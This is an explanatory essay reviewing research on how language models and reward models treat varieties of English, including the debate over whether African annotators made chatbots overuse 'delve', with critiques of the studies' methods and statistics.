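Annotators can influence a chatbot through a reward model, which scores its answers during post-training. Developers typically show annotators two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. The chatbot then learns to give answers that score highly. If the annotators dislike a variety of English, the chatbot could learn to avoid it.

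Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. They used one program to change the grammar to African American English and another to change the spelling. After the conversion, all 17 models picked the better answer less often, by an average of 4 points. For example, the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" One model rated a refusal higher in standard English but rated the answer "1234" higher after the conversion.

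The reward models also gave the converted answers much lower scores than the standard ones. But the conversions can be hard to read. "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5". Speakers rated the spelling program's output only 3.01 out of 5 on average for naturalness. A reward model might give such a sentence a low score because it looks garbled.

Mire and colleagues' results with human-written texts support that suspicion. When they compared real African American English with versions that people had rewritten in standard English, six reward models significantly preferred the standard version, nine preferred the original and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets without a question, which is an unusual input for a reward model, so the test doesn't show that the models are unbiased. But the results do mean that the strong preference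 for standard English depends partly on the conversion programs.

Yang's tests of ten reward models gave equally mixed results. Each model scored the same answer twice, once after a question in standard English and once after the African American English version. Average scores were higher after standard English for programming questions, but higher after African American English for logic and planning questions.

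When Yang instead asked for a single word naming "the greatest thing ever", the models scored words found only in the dialect texts higher than words found only in the standard ones. This is probably weak evidence about dialect, because the standard list included "Calculate" and "regardless", which would be strange answers in any variety.

#### Replies in the speaker's own dialect

Mire and colleagues found more consistent results for replies. When the question was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored replies in standard English higher than replies in African American English. The conversion programs affect this result too. It's also unclear whether favoring standard English replies is a fault. In a study by Finch and colleagues, which Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the variety as less trustworthy than one that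 used standard English.

#### Annotators or missing examples

None of this shows that annotators caused the reward models to score African American English lower. Mire and colleagues estimated that the public preference datasets behind these models contain very little of it, so the low scores may simply reflect a lack of training examples. Reward models also start as language models trained on web text, and could inherit a bias from it. Few of the preference datasets describe their annotators. To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers could have speakers and non-speakers of African American English choose between the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

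### Judging people by how they write

A model can interpret a question correctly and still rate the person asking it less favorably. To study this, Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). Their work won a best paper award at the AI, Ethics and Society conference in October 2026.

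Abdullah and Orji measured how much probability ten open models gave to words such as "reliable" and "shady" when assessing the writer of each sentence as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They found that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes. Abdullah explained to Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that this bias lies in the probabilities, so checking the models' finished answers could miss it.

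Including Nigerian varieties makes the design more informative than comparing two American ones. If models treat African American English unfavorably, the cause might be its association with Black speakers or its low prestige. Nigerian Standard English also suggests a Black writer, but it has prestige as the language of Nigerian schools and offices. If race were the only cause, models should treat it much like African American English.

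Orji argues that any difference between the four versions must come from the dialect, because all four have the same meaning. But without a paraphrase control, some of the difference could come from the rewording.

The design also can't show whether a stereotype came from web text or from annotators. Researchers can test this on open models, because developers often publish a version from before post-training. If that version already associates African American English with "shady", the annotators who helped with post-training can't have introduced the association.

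## Whether African annotators taught chatbots to write "delve"

Chatbots such as ChatGPT overuse the word "delve", and there is good evidence that the training after pretraining makes models overuse certain words. A popular explanation is that workers in Nigeria and Kenya rated the chatbots' answers and preferred the formal words they used themselves, but there is very little evidence that the raters' variety of English is the reason.

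### Hern's explanation

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) measured how often "delves" appeared in 26.7 million biomedical abstracts. The rate was 0.21 times per million words in 2020 and 14.38 in the first months of 2024. When they had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts, it used the word 183 times per million.

The journalist Alex Hern proposed an explanation for chatbots' use of "delve" in the Guardian on 16 April 2024. In the main passage, which Ugwuanyi (2026) quotes in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Hern wrote that the word is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He argued that the workers who trained the systems supplied examples in their own English, which produced "an AI system that writes slightly like an African". Willison emphasised ratings more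 in his summary of the theory, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. In rating work, annotators compare answers and vote for the best.

African annotators could have taught chatbots to write "delve" only if they supplied a good share of the examples or ratings and use the word more than Americans and Britons do. The answers they wrote or chose would also need to have favored "delve" strongly enough to change the model.

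### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's vocabulary

OpenAI described its method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), published months before ChatGPT came out. Contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so nine answers give 36. OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, which guided the language model's training.

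A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)).

Suppose raters choose the answer with fancier words 52.4% of the time, a figure from an experiment described below. The two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. OpenAI also penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, with a penalty weight of 0.02. In theory, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the fancier answer by *e*^(0.096/0.02), or about 120. Real training probably raises the odds far less, and a reward model may not learn such a small preference. But a preference too slight for any rater to notice could, in principle, greatly change a chatbot's vocabulary.

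OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which training led a chatbot to overuse a word. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Much of the later increase came from users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to responses without the personality.

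A reward can make a chatbot use a word more often for reasons unrelated to anyone's dialect, as happened with "goblin". A chatbot's frequent use of "delve" is therefore not in itself evidence of where its raters lived.

### Where OpenAI's raters came from

Nineteen of the contractors for OpenAI's 2022 paper answered a voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. One was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. OpenAI had also chosen contractors partly because they ranked answers as its own researchers did, which may have excluded some people with unusual tastes. The raters in an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were "more likely to be White and American", though 30% were Filipino.

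Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have hired many Nigerians afterwards. Juzek and Ward cite a 2023 article in Time about Kenyan workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. But identifying toxic text gives a worker much less opportunity to reward "delve" than choosing the better of two answers does.

Africans do a lot of annotation work. Wangari and Vaidyanathan report in *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce* that outsourcing firms employ people in 39 African countries, often under contracts that limit what the firms can disclose. But a record of who rated ChatGPT's answers is missing. Public preference datasets can't replace it, and they lean towards American spelling anyway.

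### What Juzek and Ward could rule out

In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward listed several possible causes of chatbots' overuse of words like "delve", including the pretraining text, the example conversations used in later training, the model's design and human feedback. They tested some of these indirectly, because OpenAI does not release its training data or the intermediate versions of its models.

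ChatGPT-3.5 uses "delves" 183 times per million words. The word appears 3.20 times per million in scientific papers on arXiv, 0.79 times in a collection of mostly news, and 0.53 times in Wikipedia. This suggests that ChatGPT isn't simply reproducing the word's frequency in its pretraining text.

To check the model's design, they compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture. The base version has only been pretrained, while the chat version has also been trained on example conversations and human feedback. They measured each version's average uncertainty when processing abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. Lower numbers mean the text was more predictable to the model.

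| Abstracts written by | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This points to the later training, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of example conversations from that of human feedback, and features of ChatGPT's style other than its favourite words could explain the difference. Juzek and Ward found no evidence that pretraining text or model design was responsible, but they suspect that both have some influence.

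They also looked for regional differences in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries. Words like "delve" were not especially common in any variety, which counts against Hern's claim. But most of the samples have only about a million words, so the corpus is too small to settle the matter. "Delve" appears 1.21 times per million words in Wikipedia. If Nigerians used it three times as often, a million-word sample of their English would still contain it no more than twice about 30% of the time.

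Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with several words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and one without. Overall, the participants showed no significant preference. When "delve" was in the first sentence, about 58% chose the version without these words, perhaps because they already associated "delve" with AI. Juzek and Ward consider the experiment inconclusive, partly because forcing particular words into an abstract can make it worse.

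### The 2025 experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. To list words that human feedback might have encouraged, they first had Llama 3.2 Base and Llama 3.2 Instruct each continue the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Only Instruct had learned from human preferences, but it also had other extra training.

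Each word then received a score based on its frequency *f* in the two sets of continuations,

score = (1/1,000) · 100 · (*f*(Instruct) − *f*(Base)) / *f*(Base).

A passage's score is the sum of the points for all its words. Each "firstly" adds 4.8 points because the word was about 4,800% more common in Instruct's text (119.2 times per million words) than in Base's (2.4 times). Of 32 words that researchers had already linked to chatbots, 28 were more common in Instruct's text than in Base's.

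This comparison also helps test a later version of the Nigerian theory, which leaves out the raters. An essay quoted by ayjay (2025) in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* attributes "delve" to Nigerian usage in the web text that models learn from. If pretraining were the main cause, Base should overuse these words about as much as Instruct does.

#### The pairs and the participants

Instruct generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained any of 21 well-known AI words, including "delve", because participants might recognise those words. For each abstract, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, and they kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

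The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Nigeria and Kenya were among the 29 countries allowed, but the paper gives no separate numbers for them. Each participant judged 20 of the pairs and completed a few attention and language checks. Almost half the participants failed the attention checks, answered too fast or did too little, which left 4,039 usable ratings.

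Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward conclude that people similar to those who rate chatbots' answers systematically prefer these words.

#### How strong the result is

The study's main test gives a *p*-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from about 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. The analysis of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings has the same flaw.

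Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. The estimate is again 52.4%, which they report as highly significant, with a *z*-value of 33.20. But that value compares the estimate with zero, and people with no preference would score 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the estimate only 1.5 standard errors above 50% (*p* ≈ 0.13). By this calculation, the experiment doesn't reliably show a preference either way.

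"Nuanced" is a further problem because one use adds 8.3 points to a version's score, more than the average total for a high-scoring version. The word scores so highly because it appeared only once or twice in Base's 2.3 million words, which made its increase in Instruct's text enormous. Participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs, perhaps because they had learned to distrust the word. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it needs a new test.

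#### No comparison group

Even a firm preference would not have supported Hern's theory, because the experiment had no participants from the United States or Britain. Americans might have chosen the same versions just as often. Anyone skimming an unfamiliar scientific abstract may take a word like "generalizability" as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward make this point, and leave open whether age, location, dialect or the rating task itself explains the result. The earlier Indian participants can't be used as a comparison because they judged different texts.

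If African raters chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time and American raters 50%, a study would need about 6,800 usable ratings from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more to account for several ratings coming from the same person. It would also need to put "delve" back in to test the word that started the argument.

### Similar words in 34 languages

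In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini complete up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its words with those of the original journalists. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 languages, including Czech, Finnish and Chinese. If chatbots' overuse of such words came from Nigerian English, one might expect it to be strongest in English.

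A taste for emphasis is not unique to Lagos. However, Juzek suggests that models could learn preferences from feedback on English and carry them over to other languages, so finding the same preferences in other languages doesn't rule out a regional origin.

Models from different companies also overuse different words. In English, the rankings of overused words for GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Haiku had a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation with Google's Gemini was only 0.46. The overused words also vary between models from the same company. In Juzek and Ward's earlier tests, GPT-4o-mini used "delves" 23 times per million words, down from ChatGPT-3.5's 183, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. It's hard to see how a stable feature of Nigerian English would produce these shifts, though a change of raters or instructions might.

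### "Delve into" in world news

Ugwuanyi searched for the phrase "delve into" in News on the Web, a much larger corpus of online news from many countries. Its frequency stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023. It was highest in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, rather than in those of Nigeria or Ghana.

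Ugwuanyi concludes that the evidence does not support Hern's claim. The evidence does undermine the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian. But Hern compared Nigeria with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and India while still using the phrase more than England or the United States. Ugwuanyi gives no figures by country that would settle this. If the ranking includes articles from after 2022, it may also partly reflect which countries' journalists used ChatGPT.

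News is poorly suited to testing a claim about business English because editors often cut formal words that would be acceptable in a proposal or a letter to a client. A fair test would compare Nigerian, British and American business correspondence from before ChatGPT's release, but companies rarely publish their letters.

If the Asian figures do reflect older habits, chatbots may have learned "delve" from Asian rather than African raters. Bangladeshi or Indian raters could have favoured the word as easily as Nigerian ones, and OpenAI's 2022 survey at least shows that the company employed some South Asian raters.

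### Nigerian writers under suspicion

The dispute affected people before anyone had tested the theory. In April 2024, about a week before Hern's article, the American investor Paul Graham posted about an unsolicited email that contained "delve". He called the word "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". The post had more than 17 million views, according to Ugwuanyi.

TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported that many Nigerians objected to Graham's post. One user, AdaErema, pointed out that Nigerian schools taught such words and that Nigerians used them in formal writing long before AI. The writer Elnathan John called the post "dangerous and colonial" and recalled that schools had flogged pupils for speaking local languages. Others said that foreign students already had to convince professors they weren't cheating.

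These replies are good evidence that the word is ordinary in Nigerian writing, though they can't show how common it is. They also weaken Graham's reasoning, because a reader who assumes that other people use "delve" as rarely as they do can mistake those people's writing for a chatbot's. As an invented example, say a chatbot wrote 20% of a group's emails, and 5% of the chatbot's emails contain "delve". If 0.1% of the emails people write themselves contain the word, an email with it has a 93% chance of being the chatbot's. If 2% do, the chance falls to 38%.

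In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang' describes a client who asked for a rewrite "with a more human touch". Olang' attributes the resemblance between his prose and ChatGPT's to Kenyan schools, where pupils memorised lists of impressive words for a composition exam, and to the formal books and papers that language models learn from. On his account, African writers and chatbots sound alike because they learned from similar texts, which could happen without any influence from annotators.

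Some writers now change their English to avoid being accused of using a chatbot. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair and colleagues, 2026), the Nigerian doctoral researcher Esther Airemionkhale describes rewording sentences that contain "delve" or "underscore", hoping reviewers will recognise that a human wrote the text.

Hern had foreseen some of this, writing that if AI sounds like African English, then African English sounds like AI, and called this "the final indignity". Ugwuanyi takes the phrase to imply that sounding African is undesirable. It can also be read as sympathy for workers who train a chatbot and then have people mistake their writing for its output. Either way, repeating an unproven theory about African annotators may have strengthened the association between African writers and machines.

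### The records that would decide it

Most of the missing evidence is probably in the files of OpenAI and its contractors.

| Part of the argument | Evidence so far | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Later training increases the use of certain words | Good, from Llama and OpenAI's goblins | Counts of "delve" at each stage of ChatGPT's training |
| Africans supplied many of the examples or ratings | Little for ChatGPT | Annotators' countries and the number of examples and ratings from each |
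| Nigerian business English uses "delve" more | Testimony, but no adequate counts | Business writing from several countries before ChatGPT |
| African raters favour it more than others do | None | Ratings of the same answers by people in different countries |

With the original ratings, OpenAI could estimate the regional preference directly. It could take pairs in which only one answer contains "delve" and model a rater's log-odds of choosing that answer as

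*a* + *b* · *k*,

where *k* is 1 for raters in Nigeria or Kenya and 0 for everyone else. A positive *a* would mean that the other raters also tended to choose answers with "delve". Hern's theory, in the version about ratings, needs a positive *b*. The model would have to account for individual raters' habits and for other differences between the answers, such as length.

OpenAI could train two reward models on equal numbers of ratings, one with ratings from Nigerian and Kenyan raters and one without, and use each to train a copy of the same chatbot. If both copies wrote "delve" equally often, the Nigerian and Kenyan ratings were not the cause. OpenAI would still have to check the example answers that contractors wrote, because Hern's original passage was about those.

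## Local words and idioms that language models miss or remove

Chatbots write "delve" so often that people notice, but they can also neglect words that speakers of many Englishes use. A model can fail to interpret these words, rarely produce them, or delete them when editing emails. Researchers have found some evidence of all three problems, mostly in small or older models. Their studies measure how models handle the words, but don't trace the problems to particular annotators or corpora.

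### Australian and Indian slang

In *Far Out*, Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested seven language models on slang such as "smoko", an Australian tea or cigarette break, and "prepone", an Indian word for moving an event to an earlier time. They took 2,540 Australian and 940 Indian phrases from Wiktionary and looked up definitions and example sentences in Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define slang. One expert from each country removed wrong or irrelevant entries, leaving 313 Australian and 64 Indian phrases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four short scenes for each phrase.

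The researchers replaced the slang with a blank and set three tasks:

1. Fill the blank with any word or phrase.
2. Fill the blank, with a hint that the answer is Australian or Indian slang.
3. Choose the answer from four slang phrases used in the same country.

Average accuracy was 2% on the first task, 4% on the second and 49% on the third, where guessing would give 25%.

The first two scores are poor evidence about understanding, because only the exact phrase counted as correct. In one scene the missing phrase was "maggot bag", Australian slang for a meat pie, and the model OLMo 2 answered "pie". The slang wasn't in the text it was given, so it can't have misread it. Its answer identified the food correctly with the ordinary word, as many Australians might. Its answer for "amber fluid", meaning beer, was "34", which is a real failure. A more useful test would be to show a model "maggot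 bag" and ask what it means.

Native speakers sorted the 120 OLMo 2 answers that were least similar to the missing phrases. They counted 13 plain equivalents, such as "pie", and 22 substitutes that were more general, such as "behemoth" for "absolute unit". The largest group, with 38 answers, was incoherent or unrelated to the scene.

The third task is more informative. These are the results for the scenes that Gemini wrote.

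| Model | Australian slang | Indian slang |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 1B | 35.5% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 39.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.9% | 80.0% |

All four models did better on Indian slang than on Australian slang, although Australia belongs to Kachru's inner circle and India doesn't. The test had only 64 Indian phrases, and the models may have done better on them only because the Indian expert kept easier ones. Some answers can also be guessed from grammar. For "I just got bitten by a ____", the options were "mossie", "gonski", "ripping" and "munted", and the last two don't fit after "a". The models were tiny by current standards, so larger ones may recognize much more slang.

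Holt, Held and Yang (2024), in *Perceptions of Language Technology Failures from South Asian English Speakers*, surveyed speakers of South Asian and American English. The South Asian speakers were more likely to recall failures with language technology, and saw vocabulary as the most noticeable problem. They reported changing both their words and their grammar to make the technology work.

### Sentiment and sarcasm in three countries

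A language model can miss a joke even when the comment contains no unfamiliar words. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australian, Indian and British cities, and comments from Reddit forums about those countries. One native speaker of each variety of English labelled the texts in that variety as positive or negative and as sarcastic or not. Two of the three annotators were also authors of the paper.

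The researchers trained nine models on each variety and tested them on the same variety. The first three rows show average F1 scores.

| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment in Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Sarcasm in Reddit comments | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Comments labelled sarcastic | 42% | 13% | 22% |

Indian English had the lowest scores throughout, but the texts also differed in other ways. Indian reviews averaged 44 words, compared with 64 for Australian and 72 for British reviews, so a model had less text to work with. Some Indian comments mixed English with another language. Sarcasm was also rarer in the Indian comments, and rare labels are usually harder to learn.

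Many of the texts may not have been recognisably Indian, Australian or British. When the Indian and British annotators guessed the variety of 300 texts, they agreed only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.26).

Srirag and colleagues found 97 dialect features in 90 Indian texts that the model Mistral misclassified, and 9 in 70 misclassified Australian texts. They suggest these features make Indian English harder for the model. But they did not count the features in texts that Mistral classified correctly, which might have contained just as many.

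#### Moving between varieties

Srirag and colleagues also trained Mistral on one variety and tested it on the others. Sentiment scores stayed fairly stable, but training on one variety improved sarcasm scores for that variety and lowered them for others. The researchers attribute this to local language and culture.

The annotators could also explain this result. The Australian annotator labelled 42% of comments as sarcastic and the Indian annotator 13%. Australians on Reddit may really be more sarcastic, or the Australian annotator may have had a lower threshold. In that case, a model trained on the Australian labels would predict sarcasm too often in Indian comments, even if sarcasm worked the same way in both countries. Second annotators relabelled 50 texts from each variety, and their agreement with the first on sarcasm was 0.47 for Australia, 0.51 for India and 0.63 for Britain. To separate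 the annotators' effect from that of the texts, all three annotators would have to label all three sets, as annotators from five countries did for CREHate.

In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?* (2016), Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had two Indian linguists relabel American tweets and forum posts. The linguists agreed with each other more than with the American annotators. One tweet joked about having to work on a sunny day, but given the heat in India, the linguists weren't sure that sunshine was supposed to be pleasant.

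The researchers then trained simple classifiers on each set of labels and tested the classifiers against the American labels. For tweets, accuracy was 80.5% with American training labels and 74.1% with Indian ones. For forum posts, it was 83.9% and 79.4%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out losses of this size, which could matter in practice. Both linguists were over 50, so age might explain some of the disagreement.

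#### Explaining the joke

*Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) asked models to detect and explain sarcasm. It used 150 comments each from the Australian and Indian parts of BESSTIE, and 150 American sentences from another dataset. The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, recognised the sarcasm.

| Prompt | American | Australian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 97% | 70% | 59% |
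| Plain request with the country named | not tested | 72% | 61% |
| Permission to search the web | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Five steps for working out the meaning | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Naming the country hardly helped Gemma recognize sarcasm, but searching the web helped a lot with Indian comments. Gemma answered that it needed more context for 43 of them without search and for only 4 with it. The number it wrongly called "not sarcastic" stayed at 18. Missing knowledge, perhaps of local people and events, therefore probably caused many of the Indian failures. With Australian comments, Gemma more often took sarcasm at face value, and searching did not reduce those errors.

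The five steps helped most, but every text in the test was sarcastic, so a program that always answered "sarcastic" would score 100%. The steps may partly have made Gemma more likely to give that answer. The explanations are better evidence. GPT-4o rated them against human-written explanations, and the average rose from 2.62 to 3.76 out of 5 for Indian comments and from 2.92 to 3.98 for Australian ones. Explanations of American texts still scored higher, at 4.92. That gap may be due less to nationality than to the source, because Reddit comments often depend on a discussion that the model wasn't given.

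### Replies to ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, 2024) studied how OpenAI's models reply to people who write in different varieties of English. They collected about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties, including letters from Kenya and India, text messages from Singapore and Reddit posts from American and British cities. GPT-3.5 replied to each message. Two researchers then looked for ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and the replies.

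The replies to American messages had 78% as many of these features as the messages did, compared with 3% or 4% for African American, Irish and Scottish English. The table shows six other varieties, with the share of messages and replies that used British spelling.

| Variety | Features kept | British spelling in messages | British spelling in replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 72% | 45% | 5% |
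| Indian | 16% | 59% | 9% |
| Nigerian | 13% | 22% | 1% |
| Kenyan | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Singaporean | 3% | 28% | 6% |
| Jamaican | 2% | 13% | 0% |

The British figure of 72% is misleading, because most of the "British" features are also ordinary American grammar, such as the "-s" in "that helps". GPT-3.5 could keep them while writing American English, and judging by the spelling column, it often did. When it kept local words from other varieties, it was often repeating them from the message. It even corrected a Kenyan writer's "nyawa-choma" to "nyama choma", the usual spelling of the Kenyan dish of grilled meat.

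It's unclear how many dialect features a good reply should keep. A friend in London answering a letter from Nairobi would also write in British English, and few Kenyans would mind. Fleisig and colleagues had no human replies to compare with GPT-3.5's, so their percentages aren't evidence that its replies were wrong.

#### What native speakers thought

Ratings by native speakers are more direct evidence of harm. Fleisig and colleagues recruited at least 11 speakers of each variety through Prolific to rate replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British messages, GPT-3.5's replies to the other eight varieties got these average ratings:

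- 19% higher for stereotyping
- 25% higher for demeaning content
- 15% higher for condescension
- 9% lower for comprehension

Speakers also rated these replies about 10% more respectful. Replies to African American English were an exception on stereotyping, as speakers rated them no worse than replies to the standard varieties.

The percentages compare average ratings, not numbers of bad replies. If replies to the standard varieties averaged a hypothetical 1.6 out of 5 for demeaning content, a rating 25% higher would be 2.0, which is still low. Each group also rated only replies to its own variety, so part of the gap could come from differences in how people use the scale or in what the messages were about. To control for this, the same speakers could rate replies to standard English versions of the same messages.

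Asking GPT-3.5 to match the writer's style raised its ratings for stereotyping by 9% and lowered those for comprehension by 6%. Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with this instruction. Its replies seemed to show better comprehension of the messages than GPT-3.5's, but its ratings for stereotyping were another 18% higher. One Singaporean called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Ugwuanyi describes a similar case, in which ChatGPT-4 rewrote an academic abstract in "Nigerian English" by exaggerating its features and borrowing heavily from Nigerian Pidgin.

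### Newer chatbots

Researchers have since repeated parts of this work with newer models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now obsolete. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differed only in their variety of English, and measured how far the replies shifted to match, excluding words copied from the request. A score of 1 means the two replies differed as much as the two requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ at all.

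Five deployed chatbots scored between 0.089 and 0.207 for British spelling, but at most 0.009 for African American English. They answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin, with scores from 0.116 to 0.502. The chatbots therefore still default to standard English, though more for some varieties than for others.

Kou and colleagues also followed ten families of open models through their training. In OLMo 2 7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 after pretraining to 0.120 after training on example answers and 0.058 after training on preferences. The score for African American English was only 0.022 after pretraining, so annotators who helped with later training can't have removed much of the dialect. Yet the model could still produce it when asked to reply in the user's variety, using its features at 57% of the rate in real texts.

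After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that preference training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. This comparison mixes spelling with grammar and vocabulary, so prestige may not be the reason. The finding links the effect to preference training but doesn't show whose preferences caused it.

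In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) used real conversations instead of constructed requests. They gave models 100 excerpts from interviews with African American English speakers and asked them to find five grammatical features, including the habitual "be". Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, reached an F1 score of 0.91. But when asked to write the next turn in the conversation, every model used fewer of these features than the speakers had, and Gemini with reasoning used the fewest. Many speakers may prefer models not to write in African American English, since those in Finch and colleagues' study trusted a chatbot less when it did.

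Researchers have mostly retested models' comprehension with fixed-answer questions, such as those that Pan and colleagues reworded, rather than by asking speakers whether a chatbot understood them.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports stereotyping results for ten models on the same kind of tenant, neighbour and roommate tests that Abdullah and Orji used. Nine showed raised negative associations with Nigerian Pidgin in the tenant test. With Nigerian Standard English, only three did in that test and none did in the other two, so race alone is unlikely to explain the bias. The paper suggests that the bias comes from web text, because models from several parts of the world show it, but those models may also have had similar training after pretraining.

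### Rewriting that removes local phrases

Many people use chatbots to polish their writing, and if the chatbot removes a local phrase, it changes what they send. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) had five small open models rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles. Of these texts, 601 were Indian, 539 American, 261 Singaporean and 89 Nigerian. Each model rewrote every text with three different prompts, producing 22,350 rewrites.

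The researchers listed 108 "cultural markers", such as "Kindly do the needful", an Indian way of asking someone to do what is necessary. For each text they calculated

loss = (markers before − markers after) / markers before.

The table shows how many markers disappeared when the prompt asked for a "more professional" and grammatically correct text.

| Kind of marker | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
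| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" becomes "take necessary action" | 37.1% |
| All | | 53.1% |

Yet Navneet and colleagues' main figure is an average loss of 10.26% across all three prompts. The choice of prompt explains little of the difference from 53%, because the average for the "professional" prompt alone was 11.56%. A more likely reason is that most texts contained no markers to remove. The collection had only 624 markers, so at least 866 of its 1,490 texts had none. The researchers write that they excluded these texts from the average, but the sample sizes in their statistical tests match the full collection. Suppose two emails out of ten contain local phrases and a model removes half the phrases from each. The average loss is 50% for those two emails, but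 10% if the other eight count as zero. The 53% figure is probably more relevant to someone who writes "do the needful".

#### Whether every removal is a loss

The larger figure also has a problem, because the model was prompted to make changes and the metric counts both welcome and unwelcome ones as losses. Someone who wants grammatically correct English for an American client may be glad to lose "discuss about", but the same person might be embarrassed if "Respected sir" became "Hello" in a letter to a senior official in Delhi.

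Of the other two prompts, one asked for better "clarity and grammar" without the word "professional", and reduced the average loss by 19%. The other added a request to preserve "cultural voice and regional expressions", and reduced it by 29%. Most of the loss remained even when the prompt asked the models to avoid it. Similarly, Nayeem and Rafiei found that requests for British English only partly removed American usage. But all three prompts asked for better grammar, which could reasonably be read as permission to change non-standard phrases.

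Navneet and colleagues also did not count American idioms. A model told to make an email more professional might delete "touch base" as often as "revert back". If so, some of the loss would come from rewriting in general rather than from a bias against Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English.

The differences between models are hard to interpret too. With the "professional" prompt, Qwen3 had the lowest average loss, at 3.5%, and Mistral the highest, at 20.5%. But Qwen3's rewritten texts were the least similar in meaning to the originals. This could be because its output included comments or reasoning that quoted the original phrases, which would count as keeping them. Navneet and colleagues attribute the differences to how developers trained the models, but did not test this.

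No Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian readers judged the results. The researchers checked their automatic measure against existing annotations and another language model's judgements, neither of which can show whether a writer wanted to keep a phrase. They could ask writers to choose between the original and rewritten versions for a particular reader, such as a manager in Mumbai or a client in Chicago.

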